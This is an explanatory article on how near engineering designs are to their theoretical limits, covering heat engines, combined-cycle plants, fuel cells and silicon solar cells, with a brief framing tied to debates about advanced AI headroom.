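# How close engineering designs already are to their theoretical limits

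## What it means for a design to be near its limit

A theoretical limit on an engineering design is a bound on its performance that follows from physical law or mathematical proof, given certain assumptions. Such limits exist for the share of heat an engine can turn into work, the share of sunlight a solar cell can turn into electricity, the amount of data a noisy radio link can carry, and the number of comparisons a computer needs to sort a list. In some of these fields, the best designs come within a few percent of the limit. In others they are far from it. Computer chips, for example, use orders of magnitude more energy than the physical minimum. The gap between the best existing design and the limit is the headroom.

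Headroom matters to anyone deciding which research is worth funding. It also matters in the debate over advanced AI, where much depends on how far a system that designs better than any human team could outdo existing technology. If a design is already close to its ceiling, more intelligence can add little to it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example that if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, a machine might improve them faster than human designers do and still never make a fork worth twice as much. She guessed that the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, but called the question open. Answering it requires examining technologies one at a time, and "near the limit" can mean several different things for each.

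### Three kinds of limit

A limit on a task applies to every design that performs it. The standard example is the Carnot limit on heat engines. Fowler writes in *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency* that "no amount of machine design" will exceed it. Replacing steam with another working fluid does not help either.

A limit on a design holds only for one class of device or method, so an engineer can exceed it by switching to another. A solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction can convert at most 33.7% of the energy in sunlight. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi put a layer of perovskite, a different absorbing material, on top of a silicon cell, and the combined cell reached 35.5%, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon perovskite tandem cell efficiency*. Stacked cells of this type have their own higher limit, about 43%.

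A conjectured limit is one that experts believe in but nobody has proved. Until October 2026, a famous example in computer science was the limit on solving the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and decades of work had improved on it only by logarithmic factors. Researchers came to assume that nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992, using a method that grew out of an algorithm discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

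The practical saving is tiny, since for a list of a million numbers, n to the power 1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and constant factors could easily outweigh that difference. The consequences for theory were much larger. Other researchers had used the 3SUM conjecture, and a similar one about shortest paths in networks, to argue that many further problems were hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, now calls those conditional results "vacuous". Their reasoning is still valid, but it starts from a false assumption. Long failure to beat a bound is evidence for it, but in this case the evidence misled nearly everyone.

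Whether a limit applies to a task or only to one design depends partly on how the task is worded. The Carnot limit applies to every device that takes in heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one. But if the task is to get electricity out of fuel, a heat engine is only one way to do it. A fuel cell makes electricity from the chemical reaction without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so the Carnot limit does not apply to it.

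### What a limit assumes

All three kinds of limit depend on conditions, and changing the conditions moves the limit. The Carnot limit assumes "two reservoirs at constant temperatures", as the University of Central Florida's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* puts it. With the hot side at 750 kelvin and the cold side at 300, an engine can turn at most 60% of the heat into work. If a better alloy lets the builder raise the hot side to 900 kelvin, the limit rises to 67%, so the engine could exceed 60% without exceeding the Carnot limit. The Shannon limit on communication likewise assumes a given signal power, bandwidth and noise statistics, so a quieter receiver raises the amount of data the link can carry.

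In mathematics the assumptions often concern which operations an algorithm may use. The new method disproved the conjecture about 3SUM, which covered all algorithms, but a proved bound with the same exponent still stands because it covers only a restricted class. It applies to algorithms that get information about the input only by checking whether simple sums of up to three of the numbers are positive, negative or zero. Any such algorithm needs on the order of n² checks. The new method falls outside that class because it scrambles the numbers with a hash function and then counts triangles in a network by multiplying matrices of integers.

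Chipmakers got past an apparent limit by deliberately working on its assumptions. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs the image. Markov (2014) calculates in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that with good optics the smallest feature should be about the wavelength divided by 2.8. For the industry's 193-nanometre lasers that is 69 nanometres, too large for transistors with 65-nanometre features. Yet manufacturers went on to use these lasers for the generations of chips named 45 to 22 nanometres, and later 14. They lit the mask asymmetrically and had computers shift the edges of its pattern until the blurred image came out right, even if the mask no longer looked much like the circuit. Light still diffracted in the same way, but the simple formula had left out what a designer could do with the mask. Markov advises anyone stuck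 at a limit that "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it".

The same paper warns that a design far from its theoretical limit may still have little room to improve. Many limits from basic physics are loose, meaning that no device may ever get close to them, and a tighter limit that nobody has worked out yet could lie between the design and the loose one. For example, two published estimates from first principles gave Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, another 150 and 600 years, while the industry's own roadmap at the time gave it 10 to 20. Some engineers therefore prefer a stricter measure. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* uses the highest efficiency that a technology can technically achieve, which takes more judgement to estimate than a thermodynamic bound but is a better guide to what could be built.

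### Output, waste and the decibel

Even when people agree on a device's theoretical limit, they can disagree about how much it can still improve, because they can measure improvement by output or by waste. Suppose an engineer raises the efficiency of a transformer, which steps the voltage of electricity up or down, from 99.0% to 99.5%. For the same input, it delivers only about 0.5% more power, but the share lost as heat falls by half, from 1.0% to 0.5%.

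Two ratios distinguish these. The gain factor is the limit divided by the present best, and it shows how many times better the output could become. For the 99.0% transformer, with a limit of 100%, it is 1.01, so no design can raise the output by more than about 1%. The loss factor is the present avoidable loss divided by the loss that would remain at the limit or after some improvement. It is 2 for the step to 99.5% and would be 10 for a step to 99.9%. If the limit is zero loss, the factor has no finite value there, so a transformer's loss factor is meaningful only for a stated improvement.

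US regulators consider both efficiency and losses. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024), a rule on the transformers that serve streets and buildings, bases its new standards on cuts in losses of between 5 and 30% and states them as efficiencies. For one common type, a single-phase, low-voltage, air-cooled unit rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes, the minimum efficiency rises from 98.60 to 99.02%. This increase of 0.42 percentage points cuts losses by 30%, from 1.40% of the power to 0.98%. These losses matter because almost all electricity passes through at least one transformer on its way to the user, as the advocacy group ASAP notes.

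A loss factor can also make an improvement look larger than it is, because it counts only avoidable losses and physics makes some losses unavoidable. A silicon solar cell cannot exceed 29.4% efficiency, and the best one reaches 28.1%, which leaves 1.3 points of avoidable loss. Halving that loss would raise the cell's efficiency to 28.75%. The loss factor would be 2, as for the transformer, but output would rise by only 2.3% and the cell would still fail to convert 71% of the sunlight. Someone short of roof space would care about the 2.3% gain, while the halved loss would mainly interest people who study cells.

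In communications, engineers usually state the distance to a limit in decibels (dB). A value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of two powers.

| Decibels | Ratio of powers | Output of a design that far below its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.009 | 99.1% of the limit |
| 1 | 1.26 | 79% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% |

Decibels are useful mainly because they add where ratios multiply. A signal that loses 3 dB in one stretch of cable and 3 dB in the next has lost 6 dB, and a quarter of its power is left. Decibels also put different technologies on one scale. The 99.0% efficient transformer is 0.04 dB short of perfect, and the best silicon cell is about 0.2 dB short of its limit. An error-correcting code that works 0.04 dB from the Shannon limit needs 0.9% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. But a decibel figure is a gain factor on a logarithmic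 scale, so it makes waste just as hard to see. Raising a transformer's efficiency from 99.0% to 99.5% halves its heat but improves it by only 0.02 dB.

### Records, products and what is already installed

A figure for "the best existing design" may refer to a record device, a product on sale or the average of everything in use, and these can differ widely. The record device is the best certified or measured example, often a laboratory sample. The record silicon cell has an area of 140 square centimetres and an efficiency of 28.1%, according to the 2026 edition of the field's standard efficiency tables, as reported in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The record for a silicon module, the sealed panel that holds many cells, is 26.4%. Modules on sale are around 24% efficient, according to Semiconductor Today.

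The record cell could improve by a factor of 1.05 before reaching the cell limit of 29.4%, and the module on sale could improve by a factor of 1.23. Raising the module's efficiency from 24% to 26.4% takes no new physics, since somebody has already built the better module, but it does take a way of making that module cheaply by the million. Only going from the record cell to the limit requires a cell better than any that exists.

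Solar panels already on roofs are even further from the limit than those now on sale. The Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives the life of a solar installation as about 20 years, so many of the panels in use were made when new panels were less efficient.

Transformers last longer still, 32 years on average by the Department of Energy's estimate. FindLaw's text of the federal regulation gives the minimum efficiency for a three-phase, low-voltage, air-cooled unit of 75 kilovolt-amperes as 98.0% if it was made from 2007 on, and 98.6% from 2016. The 2024 rule raises that to 98.88%. The permitted loss therefore falls from 2.0% to 1.4% to 1.12%. But if a unit built in 2010 to the oldest of these standards lasts the average time, it will still be running in 2042, and better new designs will not reduce its losses until its owner replaces it.

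Cost and supply also hold back the new units. Manufacturers have until April 2029 to comply with the 2024 rule. In June 2026 the Department of Energy asked for evidence on how the rule would affect factory capacity and the price and availability of materials. The department's analysis had found that most buyers would save money over a transformer's life, but it expected the average buyer of one class of three-phase unit with heavy insulation to lose $1,438.

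## Heat engines and the Carnot limit

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something colder. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations work this way, as do jet engines and car engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the largest share of the heat such an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold sides.

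### Carnot's argument

Suppose an engine takes in heat Qh from a source at temperature Th and gives off heat Qc to its surroundings at temperature Tc. Both temperatures are in kelvin, which is measured from absolute zero (15 °C is 288 K). Energy is conserved, so the work W that the engine does equals Qh − Qc.

The second law of thermodynamics adds a condition on entropy, which measures how widely energy has spread out: total entropy can never fall. A body at temperature T loses entropy Q/T when it gives up heat Q, and gains Q/T when it takes that heat in. The source therefore loses Qh/Th and the surroundings gain Qc/Tc. The engine's own entropy is the same after a full cycle as before it, because the engine ends in the state in which it began. For the total not to fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much as the source loses:

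Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th

The engine must therefore give off at least Qh × Tc/Th as waste heat. Its efficiency, W/Qh, equals 1 − Qc/Qh, so

efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

The limit holds for every heat engine because the argument for it does not depend on whether the engine uses pistons, turbines or steam. An engine reaches the limit only if total entropy does not rise, which rules out both friction and heat flow from a hotter body to a cooler one. Heat flows only when there is a temperature difference, so a real engine always falls short.

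Colder surroundings raise the limit, as a hotter source does, but a power station has to use whatever river, sea or air is nearby for cooling, so most of the progress has come from hotter sources. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Efficient Generation* (2024) quotes International Energy Agency estimates that a steam plant cooled by sea water needs 2.4% less fuel than the same plant with a cooling tower, and one cooled by dry air needs 5% more.

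### The combined cycle and its record

The most efficient large heat engines are combined-cycle power plants, which run a steam turbine on the waste heat of a gas turbine. A compressor draws in outside air and squeezes it to about 20 times atmospheric pressure, which also heats it by several hundred degrees. A combustor burns natural gas in this air. The hot combustion gas expands through the gas turbine, a series of bladed wheels on a shaft that drives both the compressor and a generator. The gas leaves the turbine at up to about 650 °C. A simple gas turbine discards this heat, but a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water in banks of tubes. The steam drives a second turbine and condenses at close to the temperature of the surroundings, and a pump returns the water to the tubes.

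Gas turbines and steam plants complement each other because their weaknesses are at opposite ends of the temperature range. A gas turbine takes in heat at a very high temperature but rejects much of it at 800 to 1,000 K, according to the University of Washington course notes *Design Features of Combined Cycle Systems*. A steam plant rejects heat at close to the temperature of the surroundings, but its steam seldom gets hotter than 900 K, even when the flame heating it is at 2,000 K. In the notes' worked example, a gas turbine converts 38% of the heat into work, and the steam turbine adds another 17 percentage points without any more fuel.

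A boiler heated by gas is hard to perfect because water boils at a constant temperature while the gas cools steadily, so there is always a stretch where the gas is much hotter than the water. Designers narrow the gap by boiling the water at several pressures. The boiling point rises with pressure, so the water can follow the falling gas temperature in steps. Some plants use as many as five pressures.

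Keadby 2, a plant in North Lincolnshire, England, built around a Siemens Energy turbine, holds the record for combined cycle efficiency. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives its efficiency as 64.18%, verified on 21 May 2024. The best plant of 2011 reached 60.75%, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011). Kelsall's *Siemens' large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency* reports that Keadby 2 also holds the record for power, at almost 850 megawatts.

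A newer plant at Anji, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, comes very close. Its first unit entered commercial operation on 30 November 2025 with a reported efficiency of 64.15% (Zheng, 2025, *CHN Energy's new power unit to cut carbon emissions sharply*). This is probably a design value and not a measurement, because *China's largest and most efficient gas turbine set to launch* (Zheng, 2025) gave the same figure in June, when the operator had just lifted the turbine into place. The operator has since commissioned a second unit of the same size, according to Enerdata's *CHN commissions a 1.7 GW CCGT power plant in Zhejiang (China)*.

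The stated efficiency of a gas-fired plant depends on how the fuel's energy is counted. Burning natural gas produces water vapour, which would release more heat if it condensed. Turbine makers normally exclude that heat and calculate efficiency from the fuel's "lower heating value". A plant rated at 64.2% on that basis is about 58% efficient when calculated from the "higher heating value", which includes the heat from condensation.

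Ordinary plants are less efficient than the record holder, even when their equipment is modern. In *Combined Cycle Trends* (Turbomachinery International, 2015), S. C. Gülen, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, found that the 20 most efficient combined-cycle plants in the United States averaged about 55% over a year of operation, and the best managed 56 to 57%, because they started and stopped, ran at part load, worked in hot weather and wore out. He later complained in *The fine print in world record efficiency claims* (Turbomachinery International, 2019) that makers' projections often omitted some of the electricity a plant itself uses, and that showcase plants had unusually favourable sites.

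### From 85% to 64%

The gap between the record efficiency and the Carnot limit depends on which temperature goes into Carnot's formula. The Japanese manufacturer MHPS has run a turbine with gas entering at 1,650 °C, a world first according to Turbomachinery International's *MHPS's T-Point 2 enters commercial operation with 60 Hz gas turbine*. MHPS put the plant's efficiency at more than 64%. With an inlet temperature of 1,923 K and surroundings at 288 K (15 °C), the Carnot limit is 1 − 288/1,923, or 85%. The gain factor for a 64.2% plant would then be 1.32.

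But this calculation assumes that all the heat enters at 1,650 °C. In a gas turbine the air leaves the compressor at about 750 K, and burning fuel warms it from there to 1,923 K, so much of the heat enters at lower temperatures. The right average is the total heat divided by the total entropy that comes in with it. If the gas needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, that works out as

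(1,923 − 750) / ln(1,923/750) = 1,246 K

With this mean temperature, Carnot's formula gives 1 − 288/1,246, or 77%. The gain factor falls to 1.20, and a plant with 64.2% efficiency is already at 83% of its limit. Plants have moved closer to the limit over time. Kail (1998) applied the same method to a Siemens plant of the day in *Evaluation of Advanced Combined Cycle Power Plants* and got a limit of 74.6%. The plant's efficiency was 58.5%, or 78% of that limit.

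The largest loss occurs in the flame. In principle, nearly all the chemical energy in natural gas could become work. Burning the gas turns that energy into heat, and in this example at most 77% of the heat can become work, so the plant has lost 23 percentage points before the gas reaches the turbine. Kail's detailed accounts show a similar loss, with combustion destroying 25% of the fuel's exergy, which is the most work a substance could do while coming into balance with its surroundings. Every turbine has this loss, though a hotter flame reduces it.

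Another 13 points separate 77% from 64%. Much of this loss comes from cooling the turbine blades, as Gülen (2019) found in *Combined Cycle Technology Trends*. He calculated the effect of removing imperfections one at a time from a gas turbine without a steam cycle, running at 1,600 °C with an efficiency of 41.4%. Together, the imperfections accounted for 12 points. The largest share came from the hot gas path, where designers have to cool the parts and stop leaks. Improving the compressor would add little, since modern ones are already about 93% efficient.

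Friction and heat transfer account for most of what remains. In the University of Washington's example, which leaves out blade cooling, the boiler destroys about 6% of the maximum work because heat crosses from hotter gas to cooler water. The steam turbine loses 5%, the gas turbine and its compressor together lose another 5%, and the condenser loses 2.5%.

In Kail's plant, 46% of the fuel's energy left as heat through the chimney and the condenser. That heat was only slightly warmer than the surroundings, so it contained just 3.2% of the fuel's exergy, and hardly any of it could have become work.

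### Why turbines do not run hotter

A hotter inlet would raise the limit and reduce the loss in the flame, but the main obstacle is how much heat the metal can withstand. The best turbine blades, each cast as a single crystal of alloy, withstand about 1,065 °C, according to the educational publisher EBSCO, but work in gas at 1,600 °C. They survive because air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out of small holes, covering the surface with a cooler film. A ceramic coating further slows the flow of heat into the metal. John Lammas, the General Electric engineer who helped create an earlier record turbine, compared the problem to "making a fireplace from wax" in an interview for *Here's Why The Latest Guinness World Record Will Keep France Lit Up* (Kellner, 2016).

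The cooling air reduces efficiency because the engine must do work to compress it and because it dilutes the hot gas, which is about 110 °C cooler by the time it reaches the first rotating blades. A hotter inlet needs more of this air unless the materials improve too. A higher temperature wastes less in the flame but more in the cooling, and *Exergy Analysis of Combined Cycles* identifies this trade-off as the main influence on how efficiency changes with inlet temperature. Blades that needed no cooling would remove the cooling side of the trade-off. General Electric already uses ceramic composites in jet engines, where the parts are much smaller than in a power station.

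Air pollution is the other obstacle. At high temperatures the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine into nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the amount rises exponentially with temperature. Keadby 2 limits the amount by mixing fuel and air thoroughly before they burn, with 25 small burners in each combustion chamber where earlier designs had 8, and by moving the gas out of the chamber sooner. Its exhaust contains 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, which a catalyst can reduce to 2. Keeping emissions low is harder at 1,700 °C, the next step designers have in view. One plan is to feed up to 30% of the exhaust back into the engine, which adds cost and complexity.

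Pipes and turbine parts in the steam cycle limit the steam to about 600 °C, so the cycle cannot make full use of gas turbine exhaust much hotter than 650 °C.

Designers have had plenty of ideas for better cycles, as Gülen recounts in *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (Turbomachinery International, 2013). In 1903 the Norwegian engineer Aegidius Elling patented a turbine that cooled the hot gas with water and used the resulting steam to do work. In the 1950s the Swiss company Brown Boveri built turbines that cooled the air partway through compression and burned fuel in two stages. The first mass-produced jet engine, the German Jumo 004 of the 1940s, ran at only 775 °C. Gülen thinks its designers could have made a turbine of the later 1,300 °C class before 1950 if they had had the right materials.

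Changes to the cycle also tend to bring new losses. Kail calculated that burning fuel in two stages would raise the Carnot limit of the Siemens plant by 2.9 points but its actual efficiency by only 0.7, because the plant would have a second combustion chamber to cool and a less efficient high-pressure turbine. The extra construction and maintenance costs cancelled the fuel savings. When the air was also cooled partway through compression, efficiency fell by half a point.

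Even so, experts have set the practical ceiling too low. Gülen put the apparent upper limit at 63% in Turbomachinery International's *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?*, which reproduces part of a 2015 paper, and Keadby 2 passed that nine years later. He had warned that such opinions can prove wrong. In 1941 a committee of eminent engineers judged the gas turbine hardly feasible for aircraft, and three years later German pilots were flying jets in combat. The thermodynamic limit of 77%, by contrast, changes only with the temperatures.

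### The Curzon–Ahlborn formula

Some writers use a lower figure as the realistic limit for a heat engine:

1 − √(Tc/Th)

An engine at the Carnot limit takes in heat across no temperature difference, so the heat flows infinitely slowly and the engine delivers no power. In 1975, the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn responded to this practical objection with a formula for an engine's efficiency when it delivers the most power. For an inlet at 1,923 K and surroundings at 288 K, their formula gives 61%.

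Their model is an ideal engine that exchanges heat with the outside world through walls. Heat crosses each wall at a rate proportional to the temperature difference across it, so the working fluid is somewhat cooler than the source when it takes heat in and somewhat warmer than the surroundings when it gives heat off. Let r be the fluid's lower temperature divided by its upper one. The engine's efficiency is 1 − r, and its power is proportional to

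(1 − r)(Th − Tc/r)

If r is as low as Tc/Th, the efficiency equals Carnot's limit, but the second bracket is zero, so no heat flows. If r is 1, heat flows freely, but the engine does no work with it. The power is greatest in between, at r = √(Tc/Th), and substituting that value gives the formula.

Keadby 2's 64.2% can exceed 61% because the formula gives the efficiency at maximum power in one model, not an upper bound. An engine in that model can be more efficient if it runs below maximum power. Power companies pay for fuel as well as equipment, so they buy larger heat exchangers than maximum power would require, which lets heat cross smaller temperature differences. The University of Washington's notes give 10 K as the usual economic choice for the smallest difference in a combined-cycle plant's boiler. Halving it would save some fuel but require roughly twice the heat-exchange surface.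 A gas turbine also differs from the model on the hot side, because its fuel burns inside the working gas and the heat doesn't have to cross a wall.

The formula came close to the measured efficiency of several older power stations, which helped make it popular. But it describes a compromise between power and fuel that changes with the price of each.

### Fuel cells

A fuel cell has no flame, so it avoids the loss that occurs in one. Fuel flows along one side of an electrolyte, a layer that conducts ions but not electrons, and air flows along the other. The reaction can proceed only if the electrons travel through an external circuit, where they do useful work.

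The Carnot limit does not apply to fuel cells, but the second law sets a higher limit for them. A fuel cell can deliver at most the free energy of the reaction, which is the part of the reaction's energy that can become work at a given temperature and pressure. By Kail's figures, the maximum work available from natural gas is about 91% of its higher heating value. It is close to 100% of the lower heating value, which turbine makers use, compared with a limit of 77% for the combined cycle in the example. Real cells fall short because of electrical resistance, the voltage needed to drive the reaction at a useful speed, and fuel that passes through without reacting.

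In September 2025 the German company Reverion, a spin-off from the Technical University of Munich, announced an electrical efficiency of 74.2%. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) reports that the result came from a pre-production unit, built into a container and running at a biogas plant in Mühlacker, in south-west Germany. If Reverion's figure and Keadby 2's use the same heating value, the unit gets about 16% more electricity than Keadby 2 from the same fuel energy. Reverion's figure already accounts for the energy needed to capture the carbon dioxide, which would lower a conventional plant's efficiency by several percentage points.

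The comparison with Keadby 2 needs care because Reverion's unit fits in a container, while Keadby 2 could supply a large city. The announcement gives neither the unit's power nor the length of the test. It also calls the result a record for thermal power plants, although a fuel cell is not a heat engine. The unit is more efficient than the best turbines built so far, but it has not passed 77%, the second-law limit for a combined-cycle plant at 1,650 °C. Reverion's goal of 80% would exceed that limit.

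### Car, truck and ship engines

Piston engines are less efficient than combined-cycle plants, but some are at least as efficient as a gas turbine on its own. At their best operating points, good petrol car engines reach about 40%, truck diesels about 45% and the largest ship diesels about 50%. The EPA puts new gas turbines without a steam cycle at 32 to 40%.

Piston engines do this well partly because the fuel burns in a nearly closed space. Bechtel's *Turbocompound Reheat Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* explains that the gas cannot expand much while it burns, so its pressure rises with its temperature and the burning fuel provides part of the engine's compression. The metal is also exposed to the hottest gas only for an instant in each cycle, whereas a turbine blade is exposed to it continuously. But a car has no room for a second engine to use the exhaust heat, and its engine spends most of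 its time far from its most efficient speed and load. Large ships have the room and run steadily for days, and some use their exhaust heat to make steam.

Gülen sees burning fuel at constant volume as one of the few changes to the cycle that could still improve gas turbines significantly. The German engineer Hans Holzwarth built turbines on that principle early in the twentieth century, and one of his later machines reached almost 26% efficiency. The first commercial gas turbine for electricity, which began operating in Switzerland in 1939 and burned its fuel at constant pressure, reached 17.4%.

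## Solar cells and the Shockley–Queisser limit

A solar cell turns sunlight directly into electricity. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the highest possible efficiency for a cell with one semiconductor junction. This limit is about 33.7% in standard sunlight. The limit for silicon, the material in most solar panels, is lower, at 29.4%, and the best silicon cell now reaches 28.29%.

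### How a cell makes current

An electron in a semiconductor can have an energy in one of two ranges. In the lower range it stays bound to the crystal's atoms, and in the upper one it can move freely. The energy difference between the top of the lower range and the bottom of the upper one is the band gap, about 1.12 electronvolts (eV) in silicon. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a voltage of one volt.

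Light comes in packets of energy called photons. A photon with more energy than the band gap can lift an electron into the upper range. The vacancy it leaves, called a hole, moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to the silicon so that one region conducts mainly electrons and another mainly holes. The boundary between these regions, called the junction, causes electrons to leave the cell through one contact and holes through the other. The electrons do work as they flow through the external circuit, then return to fill the holes.

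The current depends on how many electrons leave the cell each second, and the voltage depends on how much energy each one delivers. Power is current times voltage. An electron can drop into a hole before it leaves the cell, which is called recombination, and it then does no work in the circuit.

### From sunlight to 33.7%

Shockley and Queisser considered a nearly ideal cell. *Limits to efficiency of photovoltaic energy conversion* (Nelson, Ekins-Daukes and colleagues, 2012) lists the assumptions. Every photon with energy above the band gap frees one electron and one hole. These cool to the temperature of the cell, and all the electrons reach the contact with the same energy. Electrons and holes recombine only by emitting light.

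Even this cell wastes most of the energy it receives. Suppose its band gap is 1.34 eV. Photons with less energy pass through, so the cell can't use infrared light with a wavelength longer than about 925 nanometres. Photons with more energy free an electron, but the surplus becomes heat. A blue photon of 2.8 eV frees just one electron, which loses the extra 1.46 eV to vibrations of the crystal in about a trillionth of a second.

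Standard sunlight, the spectrum used in laboratory tests, delivers 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. Its photons above 1.34 eV can drive a current of about 35 milliamps per square centimetre. If every electron delivered the full 1.34 eV, each square centimetre of the cell would produce 35 × 1.34, or about 47 milliwatts, which is a loss of 53% before any other losses are counted.

The cell must also emit light. Imagine it in a dark room at its own temperature. The walls give off a faint infrared glow, and the cell absorbs some of it. If the cell did not emit exactly as much, it would warm up or cool down while everything around it stayed at one temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. This argument, known as detailed balance, fixes the cell's emission in the dark whatever its construction. For each unit of area, time and photon energy E, a perfect absorber emits this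 many photons:

φ(E) = (2πE² / h³c²) × 1 / (exp(E/kT) − 1)

Here T is the cell's temperature, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up φ over all energies above the band gap and multiplying by the electron's charge q gives a current, J₀. For a gap of 1.34 eV at 300 K, J₀ is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ milliamps per square centimetre.

A cell in sunlight contains far more free electrons and holes than a dark one, and its voltage V reflects that excess. Its emission grows by a factor of exp(qV/kT), which means tenfold for every 0.06 volts. If the light generates a current Jph, the current left for the circuit is

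J = Jph − J₀ × (exp(qV/kT) − 1)

At 1.08 volts the cell emits as many photons as it absorbs, and no current flows. At very low voltages the current is close to its maximum but delivers little energy. The power is greatest at 0.987 volts, where the current is 34.1 milliamps. The cell then produces 33.7 milliwatts from 100 milliwatts of sunlight, an efficiency of 33.7%.

At this voltage the cell emits about one photon for every 40 it absorbs, so emission reduces its current only slightly. The larger loss is in voltage, because each electron delivers 0.987 eV instead of 1.34 eV. If the voltage rose much further, emission would use up the whole current.

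A designer can influence where the emitted light goes but cannot prevent the emission. Nelson and colleagues compare two gallium arsenide cells. The first sat on a substrate that absorbed the light leaving its back, which lowered its theoretical efficiency limit to 30.4%. It reached 24.8%. A later thin-film cell without that substrate had a limit of 32.4% and reached 28.8%.

### The best band gap

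A smaller band gap lets a cell use more of the photons, but each electron delivers less energy. A larger gap raises the voltage but lowers the current. At 1.7 eV, for example, the ideal cell has an open-circuit voltage of about 1.4 volts but a current of only about 22 milliamps per square centimetre, and its efficiency limit is about 29%.

The peak between these extremes is broad. *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements by Intuitive Approaches* (2014) puts the limit at about 30% for gaps from 0.91 to 1.57 eV, with a maximum of 33.3% at 1.14 eV. *Triplet Excitons Reconcile Charge Generation and Recombination in Low-Offset Organic Solar Cells* (2025) gives 33.4% at 1.34 eV. Calculations can differ on the best gap and still give nearly the same efficiency because atmospheric gases absorb only some wavelengths, which gives the curve of efficiency against gap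 several peaks of similar height.

The limit also depends on the spectrum of the light. Shockley and Queisser treated the sun as a black body at 6,000 K and got 30% for a band gap of 1.1 eV (*Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films*, 2024). The higher figure of 33.7% is for sunlight at ground level, where the atmosphere has removed some of the infrared that the cell could not have used.

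### Why silicon stops at 29.4%

Silicon's band gap is close to ideal for a solar cell. Its maximum efficiency under the Shockley–Queisser calculation is about 33%, according to a lecture by the solar researcher Stefan Glunz (2014). But the calculation assumes that electrons and holes recombine only by emitting light. They rarely recombine this way in silicon, because an electron can emit a photon only if the crystal's vibrations absorb or supply some momentum at the same moment.

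Auger recombination is much more common in a good silicon cell. An electron drops into a hole and passes the energy to another free electron or hole, which then loses it as heat. *Novel High Efficiency Quadruple Junction Solar Cell with Current Matching* (2019) gives the rate as

(Cn × n + Cp × p) × (np − ni²)

where n and p are the densities of electrons and holes, ni is their density in pure silicon in the dark, and Cn and Cp are constants of the material. In a lightly doped cell in sunlight, n and p are nearly equal, so the rate grows roughly as the cube of their density. Light emission grows only as the square. As the voltage rises and the cell fills with electrons and holes, Auger recombination therefore increases faster than emission, and it holds the voltage down.

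A thinner wafer has less material in which Auger recombination can occur, but silicon absorbs infrared light weakly, so a thinner wafer also lets more of that light escape. Richter, Hermle and Glunz calculated that the best compromise is an undoped wafer 110 micrometres thick, with an efficiency limit of 29.43%. Niewelt, Steinhauser and colleagues later used better data on Auger recombination and again got 29.4%.

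*Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019) splits the limit into current, voltage and fill factor. The ideal wafer produces 43.3 milliamps per square centimetre when its contacts are joined and 0.761 volts when they are disconnected. A cell cannot deliver its full current and full voltage together, so their product is multiplied by the fill factor, here 0.892. This gives 29.4 milliwatts per square centimetre, out of 100 in the incoming sunlight. Without Auger recombination, the voltage would be about 0.88 volts.

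The 29.4% limit assumes that the wafer's surfaces scatter light in random directions, so that the light bounces around inside and the silicon has more chances to absorb it. In 2019 the physicists Sayak Bhattacharya and Sajeev John calculated that a finely patterned surface could trap light better in a thinner wafer and raise the limit to as much as 31.07%. The 29.4% limit therefore depends partly on the cell's design, although no record cell has come close enough to test it.

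### How close the records are

In 2012 the best silicon cell was 25.0% efficient. Nelson and colleagues give its current as 42.7 milliamps per square centimetre, 99% of what the ideal wafer could deliver. Its voltage was 0.706 volts, or 93% of the ideal, and its fill factor was also about 93% of the ideal. There was almost no more light to collect, so the gains since then have had to come mainly from reducing recombination and electrical resistance.

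The record has risen several times in 2026, starting with LONGi's 28.04% in January. In April LONGi (2026) announced a cell at 28.13% and a module at 26.4%. In May JA Solar and the equipment supplier Gold Stone Energy reported 28.2%, according to pv magazine's *JA Solar, Gold Stone Energy claim world's highest efficiency* (2026). LONGi took the record back in September with 28.29% (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). The gains since January closed 18% of the gap that had remained between the record and 29.4%. All these cells have both sets of contacts on the back, so no metal lines shade the front.

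The gain factor depends on which limit applies:

| Device | Efficiency | Gain factor to silicon's limit (29.4%) | To the one-junction limit (33.7%) | To the perovskite–silicon limit (43%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon cell, record | 28.29% | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Silicon module, record | 26.4% | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| Silicon module, product launched in June 2026 | 25.2% | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
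| Perovskite–silicon tandem cell, record | 35.5% | already above | already above | 1.21 |

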